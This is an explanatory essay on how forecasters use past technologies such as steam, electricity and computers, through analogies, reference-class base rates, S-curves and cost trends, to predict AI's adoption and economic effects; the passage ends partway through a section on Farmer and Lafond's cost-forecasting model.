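# How far past technologies can predict new ones such as AI: analogies, base rates and S-curves

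## What a forecast from past technologies consists of

Forecasting from past technologies means using the record of earlier technologies to predict how a new one will develop, spread and change society. Economists, central bankers, investors and computer scientists do this for artificial intelligence (AI), especially for large language models, the systems that produce text for chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The usual precedents are steam power, electricity, computers and the internet. Some forecasters compare AI with one of these. Others use a statistic from many past cases, or fit a curve to the growth of earlier technologies and extend it.

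How much will AI change work in the next ten years? A common answer is that electricity took forty years to change the factory, so ten years is too short for AI to change much. Mary Daly (2026), speaking as president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco in *The AI Moment?*, started from the maxim that "transformations take time" and gave electrification as her example, but left open whether AI would be as slow. A more optimistic answer is that machines have always created new jobs. David George (2026) defends it in *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy*, written for the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. People who distrust the steep charts of AI's improvement reply that every exponential flattens. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten), finds this slogan annoying but concedes that it is technically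 true.

### The steps behind the three answers

These answers lead to quite different expectations, but forecasters reach them in the same way. They pick some past cases, state what the cases have in common, assume that AI shares it, and predict the same outcome for AI.

| Answer | Past cases | What they share | Assumption about AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity took forty years | Electricity, often with steam and computers | Firms had to reorganise before output rose | Firms must reorganise around AI too | Little change to work within ten years |
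| Machines have always created new jobs | Mechanised farming and weaving, cash machines | Cheaper production raised demand and brought new tasks for people | AI will leave or create enough tasks for people | Different jobs, no lasting mass unemployment |
| Every exponential flattens | Epidemics, aircraft speed records | Growth ran into a limit | AI is close to a limit of its own | AI levels off before it transforms work |

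Historians can check the past cases and what they share, but they can't check in the same way whether AI will resemble those cases, and most of the disagreement is about that. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of attempts to predict when AI will match people across most intellectual work, describes one such dispute. One camp holds that slow precedents may not apply to systems that can speed up their own integration into firms. The other replies that regulatory approval, liability, reorganisation and infrastructure will delay adoption however capable the systems become. The two camps can agree on when electricity was adopted and still disagree by decades about when AI will be.

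A shared label also doesn't settle whether AI will follow the path of earlier technologies. Many economists class AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that has many uses across the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) contrasts steam power with a better bread oven, which makes bakers more effective but doesn't change the rest of the economy. AI plausibly belongs with steam. But in *AI and the euro area economy*, a European Central Bank speech, Philip Lane (2026) argues that AI could also raise the productivity of innovation itself, whereas earlier general-purpose technologies mainly made existing processes faster and cheaper. If he is right, AI could affect the economy as broadly as steam and electricity did, but at a different pace.

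The slogan about exponentials is incomplete in a different way. Growth that must stop some day could stop next month or in thirty years. To answer a question about the next ten years, the forecaster has to add the premise that AI's limit is near, and the fact that epidemics end does not show that it is.

### Why forecasters use precedent at all

The case for using precedent comes from research on planning. *Beware the ‘inside view’* describes a team that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled in the 1970s to write a textbook and curriculum on decision-making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of weekly meetings, he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take, and the estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40%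 had never finished and the others had needed seven to ten years. The team's book took eight. Fox had known the record of similar teams, but his own estimate was in line with everyone else's because he had not connected that record with his own project.

Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky called the team's method the inside view, which bases a prediction on the details of the case itself, such as how many chapters are written and how many remain. The outside view bases a prediction on the record of similar cases. Those cases are the reference class, and the base rate is how often an outcome occurred among them, here a 40% rate of failure. Illnesses, divorces and trouble with bureaucracies delay projects, but planners leave them out because each one is improbable. The outside view accounts for such delays without forecasters having to foresee them, because the record of past projects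 already includes their effects.

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, attributed over-optimistic forecasts to the inside view and observed that decision makers tend to treat their problems as unique. Jason Collins, in *The outside view*, cites figures from Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, showing that cost forecasts were typically out by 44% for railways, 33% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. McKinsey Quarterly describes an exercise in which a group of investors found that their median expected return was more than double that of the most similar investments.

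A base rate is only a starting point, which the forecaster then adjusts for what is special about the case. Collins reproduces a worked example by Lovallo and Kahneman from 2003. Films of a certain kind sell $40 million of tickets on average, an executive's hunch for a new one is $95 million, and such hunches correlate with results at 0.6. The less reliable the hunch, the closer the forecast should move to the average. The standard formula is average + correlation × (hunch − average), so 40 + 0.6 × 55 = $73 million. (The example as printed arrives at $62 million, because it applies the 0.6 the wrong way round; on that version a perfectly reliable hunch would count for nothing.)

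Anyone who wants to repeat this for AI lacks both inputs, the average and the correlation. Flyvbjerg has a database of major projects, but Kishtainy's list of general-purpose technologies since the Industrial Revolution has only three entries before AI: steam, electricity, and information and communications technology. Three cases are too few for a useful average, and there is no track record of hunches about such technologies from which to compute a correlation. Collins also cites a 2012 study of private-equity decisions in which an outside view did better than a few analogies familiar to the decision maker. "Electricity took forty years" is a familiar analogy, so the planning research supports it less than its users tend to suppose. The research does give good reason to distrust anyone, enthusiast or sceptic, who argues from the details of AI alone.

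### Capability, adoption and effect

"Progress" in AI can mean three different quantities. Capability is what a technology can do. Adoption is how many people or firms use it, and for how much of their work. Its spread among possible users is called diffusion. Effect is what the technology changes in the economy, such as output, wages or the number of people in a trade. *AI as Normal Technology* matches different measures to different stages: benchmarks (standard tests) for capability, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the later adaptation of firms and institutions.

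Adoption, hours of use and productivity gains can differ widely, as the figures in Narayanan's slides from the first years of ChatGPT show. Some 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours, and the gain in labour productivity was between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. Adoption also has more than one meaning. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that workers can use AI where their firm has not adopted it, and that firms can adopt it without their workers using it.

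Forecasts of these quantities are usually curves. One such curve is exponential growth, in which a quantity grows by a constant percentage each period. Duke University's *the ai bottle applying the arithmetic of bartlett to intelligence* (2026) retells the physicist Albert Bartlett's example of bacteria that double every minute and fill a bottle at midnight. At 11:55, five doublings before it is full, the bottle is still 97% empty.

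An S-curve, or sigmoid, starts in much the same way and then slows towards a ceiling. Suppose a new tool spreads among 1,000 firms, and the number using it each year is 10, 20, 39, 75, 139, 244, 393, 564, 721, 838, 912. These numbers follow the logistic curve, the most common kind of S-curve. At first the number almost doubles each year. The largest yearly gain, 171 firms, comes as the total passes 500, which is the inflection point. After that, the yearly gains shrink because fewer firms are left to adopt the tool.

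A technology may keep improving as fast as ever while its adoption levels off. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) models AI capability as growing exponentially while adoption follows a logistic curve with its own ceiling. If the 1,000 firms follow such a model and capability doubles every year, then after ten years adoption has nearly flattened at 912 firms, while capability is 1,024 times its starting level. Someone who saw only the adoption figures could easily conclude, wrongly, that AI itself had stopped improving.

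Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but had apparently reached only 200 million a year later. Growth slowed once the curious had signed up, which was no evidence about how good the next model would be. They also describe a jump in capability that barely changed adoption. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day.

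A technology's effects can differ from what its capabilities and adoption suggest. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* judges that he was not wrong about the technology, since the American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products that the US regulator has cleared. Hospitals also adopted them, and the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology. Yet according to Prospect, it has 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. An ageing population needed more scans, and reading a scan is one task in a job that also includes checking patient histories, deciding what is urgent and signing off reports.

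Some gains never appear in output figures. Korean workers surveyed for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) saved 3.8% of their time with generative AI and used the saving to work less intensely. Other innovations do raise output but lift productivity growth only while they are spreading, as Baily, Byrne and colleagues describe in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026). If a tool makes every worker 10% more productive and takes ten years to reach everyone, it adds roughly 1% a year to growth for a decade and nothing afterwards, though output stays 10% higher. General-purpose technologies may add to growth for longer because they keep improving and lead to further inventions.

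The three quantities influence one another. People stop using a tool that cannot do the job, and Narayanan argues that AI must now learn from use in the real world, so slow adoption would also hold back capability. But a forecaster who sees one curve bend and predicts a bend in another has to explain the connection, which the shape of the first curve does not do.

### How a precedent can mislead

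The most obvious way a forecast can fail is by getting the direction of change wrong. ScienceAlert's *The Real AI Risk Isn't Mass Unemployment, Economist Warns* reports that the number of US bank tellers rose by 10% over thirty years as cash machines spread, because the machines made branches cheaper to open. Someone who used that experience to forecast the effect of mobile banking would have predicted further growth in branch staff, but their numbers are now falling steeply.

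A forecast based on a precedent can also be right about the direction of change but wrong about its speed. Kishtainy cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam raised productivity only after 1830, decades into the Industrial Revolution, and adds that the gains from computing came far faster. A forecaster who relied on steam would have correctly predicted that computers would raise productivity, but would have expected the gains much too late. Lane's speech (ECB, 2026) cites calculations that general-purpose technologies have been adopted faster in recent decades. If that continues, AI forecasts based on older precedents will tend to be too slow.

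False precision is harder to notice, because the forecast may look well founded. Kahneman's team took eight years, within Fox's range of seven to ten, but Kahneman calls the match a fluke, because a well-chosen reference class gives only a rough estimate. The "forty years" of electricity depends on the starting date. Daly starts with Michael Faraday's work on electric current in 1830 and gets nearly a hundred years. She also dates the origins of AI to the 1940s and 1950s, and concludes that its transformation is already well under way. A hundred years from 1950 ends in 2050, while forty years ended in 1990 if counted from 1950 and ends in 2062 if counted from the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

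## Choosing which past cases to compare with

A base rate depends on the reference class, and any single case belongs to many classes. The Victorian logician John Venn used the example of an Englishman with tuberculosis who is thinking of moving to Madeira. Suppose that nine out of ten Englishmen suffer from living there, while nine out of ten people with tuberculosis benefit. Both statistics can be correct, but the man's chance of doing well on the island is 10% if he is classed as an Englishman and 90% if he is classed as a tuberculosis patient.

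Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The natural remedy is to use a narrower class, here consumptive Englishmen in Madeira. The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. His rule often helps, but it gives no answer when doctors have good records of Englishmen and of consumptives but none of consumptive Englishmen. Narrowing also has a limit, because the only class that fits the man perfectly contains just him, and it has no recorded outcomes until he has been to Madeira.

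Many philosophers thought this was a defect of the theory that defines probability as frequency. Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it also arises for theories in which probability measures evidence or a person's degree of belief, if those theories give any real guidance on what number to choose. He proposed treating every probability as conditional on a description. The man's chance given that he is English and his chance given that he is consumptive are then correct answers to separate questions. Hájek conceded that this leaves the practical problem of which answer to act on, which the man faces when he decides whether to board the ship.

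The choice of class mattered little for Kahneman's textbook team because similar classes gave similar forecasts. If Fox had compared the project with textbooks in general, or with committee projects, he would very probably still have expected a long delay. AI, however, is a kind of software, a general-purpose technology, a way of automating work, the object of an investment boom and the goal of a seventy-year-old research field. Even with accurate records, a forecaster can get a different forecast from each of these classes.

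### Reference class tennis

In June 2008 the economist Robin Hanson applied Kahneman and Lovallo's advice to the "singularity", a sudden and drastic acceleration of change that many people expect machine intelligence to cause. He complained in *Outside View of Singularity* that nearly everyone who wrote about it imagined in detail how it might happen. Hanson looked instead at the long record of growth. He found steady rates with rare jumps to faster ones, and linked the faster modes to animal brains (some 600 million years ago), humans (2 million), farming (10,000) and industry (200). He presented machine intelligence as a plausible cause of the next jump in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. *How Many Singularities Have There Been?* (2008) quotes his estimate that each new era grew 60 to 250 times as fast as the one before. After a jump of that size, an economy that had been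 growing by 3.5% a year, and so doubling every twenty years, would double in one to four months.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who then shared a blog with Hanson, published a dialogue on the limits of such reasoning, *The Outside View's Domain*. In it, Plato argues that the dead must live again, because death is to life as sleep is to waking, and sleepers wake. When his opponent Phaecrinon objects that death and sleep are different, Plato accuses him of taking the inside view, like the manager of a late software project who thinks his project is special. Phaecrinon then asks why life isn't like a candle, which burns out and does not light again the next day. Plato only insists that the likeness to sleep is self-evident.

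Plato's worry is justified, because planners who may reject any reference class they dislike will keep missing their deadlines. Phaecrinon answers that the outside view works for textbooks and Christmas shopping because much the same causes, including the same unforeseen delays, operate each time, whereas sleep and death have different mechanisms. He adds that engineers reached the Moon by detailed calculation, with no earlier landings to count. People who disagree about a mechanism can also look for a test, which they can't do when each simply finds a different resemblance obvious.

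Hanson objected that he had offered causes for his growth jumps as well as a pattern, and that a resemblance may look superficial to someone who doesn't know the theory behind it. He also doubted that most people who reason from mechanisms do it well. An essay Yudkowsky wrote the same month gives that doubt some support. In it he ridiculed the idea that a neural network would become intelligent because it resembled the brain. He was right that the resemblance guaranteed nothing, but a reader who took the essay as a forecast would have dismissed the method that went on to produce today's language models.

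Hanson and Yudkowsky continued the argument at book length. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky called their kind of stalemate "reference class tennis". A contributor to his website had put the singularity in a class with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, and dismissed it because that class had an alleged success rate of 0%. Hanson put it in a class with farming and industry, which had both happened.

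By 2021 people were using "outside view" so loosely that *Taboo “Outside View”*, by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed dropping the phrase. He had heard it applied to extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, correcting for one's own enthusiasm and distrusting whatever sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of the uses involved a reference class. One well-known model of AI timelines was on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views.

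Kokotajlo complained that these other methods got undeserved credit from the good reputation of reference classes. He asked forecasters to name the method they had used, and to call it an analogy when the sample is small or the resemblance is loose. By that rule, both Hanson's growth jumps and "electricity took forty years" are analogies. Some readers replied that the distinction between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms is still useful, and one thought that the slogan "taboo the outside view" had made conversations worse. These readers could still accept his practical advice to name the method used.

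### A worked example: when will AI match people?

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Tom Davidson (2021) asked how likely researchers were to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost. He deliberately ignored how good AI had become, and imagined a forecaster who knows when the field began, how fast its resources have grown, and that it has not succeeded yet.

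In the simplest version, as Epoch AI explains it, each calendar year is one attempt with a constant but unknown chance of success. Let p be the chance that the forecaster would have given to the first year. If p is 1/50, she starts as though she had already watched 50 attempts, one of them successful. Every real year of failure adds an attempt without a success. The usual starting date for AI research is 1956, so by 2026 she has seen 70 failures, which makes one success in 120 attempts. She therefore puts the chance of another failure next year at 119/120, and if that year does fail, the chance of failure in the year after at 120/121. The probability of ten more failures in a row is

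119/120 × 120/121 × … × 128/129 = 119/129,

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The chance of success within ten years is the remaining 10/129, or about 7.8%. In general, after n failed years the chance of success within m more years is

m / (1/p + n + m − 1).

The reference classes come in when the forecaster chooses p. Davidson used four:

- **Goals of serious scientific fields.** He listed 11 ambitious goals that such fields had achieved, in a median time of 75 years. An optimistic reading gives a new field even odds within 50 years, which makes p about 1/50. A more cautious one gives it a 25% chance within a century, which makes p 1/300.
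- **Technologies that scientists are trying to build now.** If he gave a high p to every ambitious project under way, the model would predict more breakthroughs per decade than he found credible. He capped p at 1/100.
- **Developments that transformed work and society.** These are rare. Assuming two in history, and adjusting for the faster pace of modern progress, he put p below 1/130.
- **Notable mathematical conjectures.** The research group AI Impacts found that an open conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of a solution in the next year.

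The table puts these values into the formula, with 70 failed years behind and ten years ahead.

| Reference class | p | Chance of AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Goals of scientific fields, optimistic | 1/50 | 7.8% |
| Technologies that scientists are trying to build now | below 1/100 | below 5.6% |
| Developments that transformed society | below 1/130 | below 4.8% |
| Mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | about 4.0% |
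| Goals of scientific fields, cautious | 1/300 | 2.6% |
| Low end of Davidson's preferred range, from no single class | 1/1000 | 0.9% |

Davidson considers the data on mathematical conjectures the best of the four sets, but he finds that class the least informative because proving a conjecture has little in common with building AGI. Scientific fields are the most relevant class, but he had to estimate many of the numbers for them using his own judgement.

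The choice of p, the chance of AGI in the first year of research, affects the forecast more than seventy years of failure do. In 1956 a forecaster with p = 1/50 would have given AGI a 17% chance of arriving within ten years. After the failures since then, she would give it 7.8% for the next ten. With p = 1/1000, her estimate would have fallen only from 1.0% to 0.9%, because she never expected success so soon. Davidson concludes that people who think AGI very unlikely by 2036 cannot get that confidence from the field's past failures, and must have thought from the start that it would take centuries. A forecaster cannot avoid the choice by claiming ignorance. Setting p to 1/2 gives roughly Lindy's law (the expectation that a thing will last about as long again as it already has), but it also implies that AGI had an even chance of arriving in the first year.

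The choice of starting date also affects the estimate. With p = 1/50, the probability of success between 2020 and 2036 is 12% if the attempts began in 1956 and 19% if they began in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. It falls to 0.23% if one counts every attempt to save labour since 5000 BC. Davidson rejects this figure because a year in the Bronze Age saw far less technical progress than a recent one. When he gives earlier years less weight, it rises to roughly 5%.

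Davidson also varied what counts as an attempt. When he counted each calendar year, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4%. It was 8% when he counted each 1% increase in total research effort, and 15% when he counted each 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest system. Research and computing were both growing fast, so these definitions gave more attempts before 2036 than calendar years did. Averaging over these versions, and allowing some chance that AGI is impossible, he got 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. If nobody builds AGI by the end of 2025, the 8% falls to 4.6%.

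Parts of Davidson's model are out of date. His cautious assumption for 2036 was that the most expensive training run would use $100 million of computing, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that. A bigger limitation is that the model records only whether AGI has arrived, so improvements in what AI could do between 1966 and 2026 don't affect its estimates. Davidson thought in 2021 that this made his near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were still far from AGI. Language models have improved so much since then that the estimates may now be too low for the same reason.

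### Steady growth or acceleration

Forecasters can also reach opposite conclusions from the same data. Output per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year for about 150 years, through electrification, cars, computers and the internet. If that continues, people will be about 80% richer in thirty years, and AI will be the latest in a series of inventions that kept growth at its usual rate.

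World output over ten thousand years looks different. It took many centuries to double among early farmers, and about twenty years in the late twentieth century. Anyone who extends this longer record expects growth to speed up again. Both records include the last 150 years, and the forecasters disagree only about how far back to look.

Hanson described the acceleration as a few sudden jumps. David Roodman, an economist who modelled it for Open Philanthropy in 2020, treated it as a continuous process in which a larger economy grows faster. Suppose every doubling of output also doubles the growth rate. If one doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 50 and the one after that 25, so infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years. Roodman fitted a more flexible version, with random shocks, to estimates going back to 10,000 BC, and the median date at which output became infinite was 2047. He took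 this as a sign that the world economy may be much less stable than the last century suggests, not that output would actually become infinite.

Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, criticised this reading of history in the same year. He argued that estimates of output and population before about 1500 are little better than guesses, and that they support a smooth acceleration barely more than they support a long period of slow growth followed by one large jump at the Industrial Revolution. If there was only one jump, the ten thousand years contain one relevant event and no trend. World growth has also slowed since the 1960s, whereas Roodman's equation implies that it should have risen.

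This criticism weakens the case for acceleration considerably, but it doesn't establish that growth will stay steady. That depends on what has kept it steady so far. A common explanation for the earlier acceleration is a loop in which more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas raised output. The loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. Since then, rich countries have needed more and more researchers to keep growing at the same rate. Davidson cites an estimate that the effective number of researchers in the United States rose by 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014.

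If AI can do the work of researchers, extra output could again fund more research, which could raise output further. If important steps still need people, growth over the last 150 years is the better guide. Past growth can't show which of these is true, because no past economy had machines doing its research.

### Forgotten failures

Davidson acknowledges that his list of 11 scientific successes is skewed because people remember the fields that succeeded. If the 11 came from 44 comparable efforts, the success rate was 25%, but the list would show none of the 33 failures. The list also makes success look too quick, because it leaves out slow projects that are still under way. A project that began in 1950 and needs 200 years cannot be on it yet. Physicists have pursued fusion as a source of electricity since the 1950s, but their work will raise the average time to success only if they succeed.

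The usual precedents for AI, such as steam and electricity, are classed as general-purpose technologies because they transformed the economy. How long they took to do so is useful only if there is a separate reason to think that AI will transform it too. People who ask about AI's economic effects rarely start with supersonic passenger flight, which also had governments and leading engineers behind it. Concorde made its last flight in 2003 and had no successor.

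Selection can also make a record look worse than it was. The class "beliefs in the coming of a new world" has a success rate near zero partly because people leave out the beliefs that came true. Anyone who predicted in 1780 that machines would multiply output many times over was right, so nobody now groups that prediction with the failed prophecies.

Forecasters can reduce this bias by choosing cases before they look at the outcomes. Davidson suggests listing technologies that people predicted between 1850 and 1920 and that seemed wildly ambitious at the time, then counting how many arrived. Such a list would include the failures, but forecasters would still have to decide which predictions resemble AGI.

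### What makes an analogy strong

Forecasters have so few past cases that they need analogies, and some way to tell good ones from bad. The philosopher Mary Hesse pointed out in the 1960s that a likeness between two things supports a prediction only if the shared features helped to cause the outcome in the known case. For example, electricity and AI both have many uses, but this supports a forecast of slow AI adoption only if having many uses helped slow the adoption of electricity.

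The philosopher Paul Bartha, who wrote a 2010 book on analogical reasoning, developed the idea into something close to a procedure. The analyst first states how the outcome came about in the old case, then gives a reason to think that the same causes could operate in the new case, and checks for any difference that would stop them.

These steps show why cash machines are a poor guide to the effect of mobile banking. Teller numbers grew after cash machines arrived because the machines made branches cheaper to open. Mobile banking doesn't do this, and it gives customers less reason to visit a branch. A careful forecaster could have noticed this difference before teller numbers began to fall.

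By Bartha's procedure, the candle is also a better analogy for death than sleep is. A sleeper wakes because the body keeps working through the night, and in death it stops. A flame and a living body both depend on a continuous chemical process, and neither restarts by itself after that process ends. Plato and Phaecrinon could not settle the question by comparing appearances, because the answer depends on physiology.

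The strength of an analogy depends on the outcome being predicted. Electricity may be a good guide to what it costs firms to reorganise, but not to whether AI will prove difficult theorems. Adding more cases helps only when they share the relevant causes, and technologies improve at such different rates that "technology" by itself is a very broad class. Sometimes past cases can't support a prediction because nobody knows the causes well enough. Historians still dispute why the Industrial Revolution happened when it did, so anyone who uses it to predict a second one is relying on a disputed explanation.

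### The reply that AI is different

People who expect drastic change often respond to base rates by saying that AI is different. In 2026 critics objected that people could use this response to dismiss any base rate. The forecast is about a future superintelligence, which no sample of past cases includes. A sufficiently intelligent system will supposedly find a way around whatever obstacle slowed earlier technologies. Because nobody has specified the system, defenders of the forecast can assume it differs from the precedents in whatever way they need. Evidence from present-day AI can't count against their claim, since the claim is about later systems. One person can then put the probability of drastic change at 1% and another at 50% given the same facts, and no observation would bring them closer.

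This is a good objection to the unsupported claim that AI is different, but it does not show that AI resembles past technologies. The fact that electricity did not automate all intellectual work is poor evidence that AI won't, because electricity offered no way of doing such work and AI developers are trying to build systems that do it. People who call AI a normal technology can also make their view impossible to disprove, if they would describe any speed of adoption as normal.

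Anyone who claims that a new technology differs from past ones has to name the difference and explain how it affects the outcome in question, such as the delay between a technology's invention and its widespread use. "AI is more intelligent than a dynamo" doesn't explain why that delay would be shorter. A better argument is that AI can rewrite a firm's old software, which used to take programmers years, and so would reduce one cause of delay. People can check this by comparing how long such projects take in firms that use AI for them and firms that don't. But faster software rewriting is no reason to expect a regulator to approve a medical device any sooner, so the record of earlier devices remains the better guide to that delay.

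## Whether technologies follow one common pattern

If all technologies developed in much the same way, a forecaster would not have to choose between steam, electricity and computers as an analogy for AI. According to several well-known theories, technologies do follow a common pattern. Some of these theories describe a sequence of events, such as the fall of established firms, and others describe a curve, such as the decline of a product's cost.

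### Disruptive innovation

The best-known pattern in business is disruptive innovation, which Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School described in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), a book about why well-managed companies fail. In this pattern, a new product starts out cheaper and worse than the established one, then improves until its makers displace the firms that dominated the market.

Christensen developed the theory from the history of computer disk drives. In 1981 the usual drive for minicomputers, the mid-sized machines of the time, used 8-inch disks, held 60 megabytes and cost about $3,000. A new 5.25-inch drive cost about $2,000 but held only 10 megabytes, so each megabyte cost four times as much. Minicomputer makers had no use for it, but makers of the first desktop computers wanted a drive that was small and cheap. Christensen explained what followed in four steps:

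1. The established firms went on improving their drives for their existing customers.
2. Capacity grew faster than customers' needs. The large drives came to offer more than most buyers wanted, and the small ones came to offer enough.
3. The established firms could have made small drives, but their managers saw little profit in them.
4. Newcomers moved up into the minicomputer market, and the established firms lost their position.

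Of the 17 firms that made disk drives in 1976, all except IBM had failed or sold out by 1995.

The historian Jill Lepore attacked the theory in the New Yorker in 2014. In a passage reprinted on the education blog e-Literate, she objected that Christensen had built it on handpicked case studies. She also argued that the disk-drive history didn't fit. Seagate, one of the firms that smaller drives had supposedly hurt, was the industry's largest company the year the book appeared. Christensen replied angrily that she had ignored his later work, in which he had revised the theory. He did agree that people overused it, as the business professor Andrew King (2017) notes in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*.

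King and Baljir Baatartogtokh had meanwhile tested the theory on Christensen's own examples, and published the results in 2015 in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*. They took the 77 cases in his first two books and asked about 80 experts on those industries whether each of the four steps had occurred. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) lists the counts:

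| What the experts confirmed | Cases out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Established firms were improving their products | 53 |
| Improvement went beyond what customers needed | 17 |
| Established firms could have responded but did not | 47 |
| Established firms floundered | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

Seven of the 77 cases, or 9%, showed all four steps. The scoring favoured the theory, because King and Baatartogtokh counted a step as confirmed when experts on the case disagreed about it. If the four steps were unrelated, between four and five of the 77 cases would still have shown all of them by chance, which is not many fewer than seven.

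As a forecasting tool, the theory has a hit rate of between 41% and 100% in these cases, not 9%. A forecaster would observe the first three steps and predict the fourth. Improvement went beyond customers' needs in only 17 cases, so between 7 and 17 cases went through the first three steps, and 7 of those ended as the theory predicts. The hit rate would probably be lower in new cases, since Christensen chose these as examples of disruption.

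The economist Joshua Gans objected on Digitopoly that the test was too literal. He would use the first condition only to select cases, drop the second as a side issue, and count a firm as disrupted only if it never recovered. One of the study's authors replied that the second condition can't be dropped, because it is the basis for Christensen's claim that established firms neglect the cheaper end of the market and leave it open to newcomers. The two sides therefore disagree about what the theory is, and a forecaster has to settle that before applying it to a new technology.

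Christensen's own forecasts ran into the same difficulty. In 2007 he expected the iPhone to fail because he saw it as an improved phone competing with established phone makers. King recounts that Christensen later classed it as disruptive, but to personal computers. The theory could fit either outcome, depending on which industry he compared the iPhone with.

Even a correct forecast about the technology can mislead a firm. Christensen advised the film manufacturer Kodak on its response to digital photography, and for a time Kodak was the largest maker of digital cameras in North America, with 28% of the market. It still went bankrupt. Digital cameras earned little because their owners bought no film. Kodak's rival Fujifilm used its knowledge of chemistry to make coatings for flat screens, and survived. King concludes that the kind of disruption Christensen described does happen, but rarely.

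In *I left consulting to begin teaching at Dartmouth*, Scott Anthony (2025) applies the history of disruption to AI. The transistor was first used commercially in hearing aids, decades before it reached the telephone networks its inventors had designed it for. By analogy, he suggests watching AI in countries with few teachers and doctors, where people compare it with having no help at all. He also expects companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to have limited lives as independent firms unless they find business models that larger rivals can't copy. Anthony calls disruption "predictably unpredictable" and gives no dates. His patterns are useful for deciding where to look for early changes, but not for estimating how much AI will change work in ten years.

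### A forecast with dates

In a 2017 report for the think tank RethinkX, James Arbib and Tony Seba predicted that fleets of self-driving electric taxis would provide 95% of the passenger miles travelled in the United States within ten years of regulatory approval. They assumed approval around 2021 and so expected the change by 2030. They argued that once a new product is several times cheaper than the old one, people switch along a steep S-curve. They expected a driverless taxi that runs all day to cost far less per mile than a private car, so most people would stop buying cars.

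The 2030 deadline has not passed, but the forecast is far from being met. Waymo, the largest American operator, gave roughly 14 million rides in 2025. Even at ten miles a ride, that is 140 million miles, less than 0.01% of the more than 3 trillion miles Americans drive in a year. The report also predicted that world oil demand would peak at about 100 million barrels a day around 2020 and then fall steeply, but demand has since risen above that level.

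Batteries became much cheaper, as the report predicted. The delay came from the driving software, which took longer than expected to become safe and had to be introduced city by city. The forecast depends on when the ten years start, and the general pattern can't supply that date. A defender could therefore say that the ten years have not properly begun, since most of the country still has no such taxis. Adoption may still rise steeply, but the pattern gives forecasters little help in predicting when.

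### Does performance follow an S-curve?

In 2005, the marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested the more modest claim that each technology's performance follows a single S-curve. Many managers believed this and used it to judge when to abandon an old technology for a new one. Sood and Tellis traced the performance of 14 technologies used in lighting, computer memory, printers and display screens.

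They found that technologies did not follow a single S-curve. Performance typically stayed level for years, jumped, and then stayed level again. A manager who mistook the first long plateau for the technology's limit would have abandoned it before its largest gains. Some new technologies also outperformed the old ones from the start, whereas in Christensen's pattern the new technology starts out worse.

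Fourteen technologies from four markets are a small sample, and the result concerns performance, not adoption.

### Costs that fall by a constant percentage

Cost has given researchers a more regular pattern. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. The generalised form of Moore's law says that a technology's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year:

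cost after t years = starting cost × e^(μt)

The logarithm of the cost follows a straight line over time, and its slope μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative if the cost is falling. With μ = −0.10, the cost falls by 9.5% a year and halves about every seven years.

Doyne Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 66 technologies, many of them industrial chemicals. The rates differ enormously:

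| Technology | Change in cost per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −57% | 10 months |
| Hard disks | −44% | 1.2 years |
| Transistors | −39% | 1.4 years |
| Solar modules | −10% | 7 years |
| Danish wind turbines | −4% | 17 years |
| Aluminium | −2% | 35 years |
| Crude oil | no clear trend | – |
| Nuclear electricity | +14% | – |

At the transistor's rate, a product becomes about 150 times cheaper over ten years, while at aluminium's rate it becomes 18% cheaper. Both technologies get cheaper exponentially, but knowing that is useless for forecasting without the rate.

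Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how far ahead such a trend can be trusted. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + a random shock

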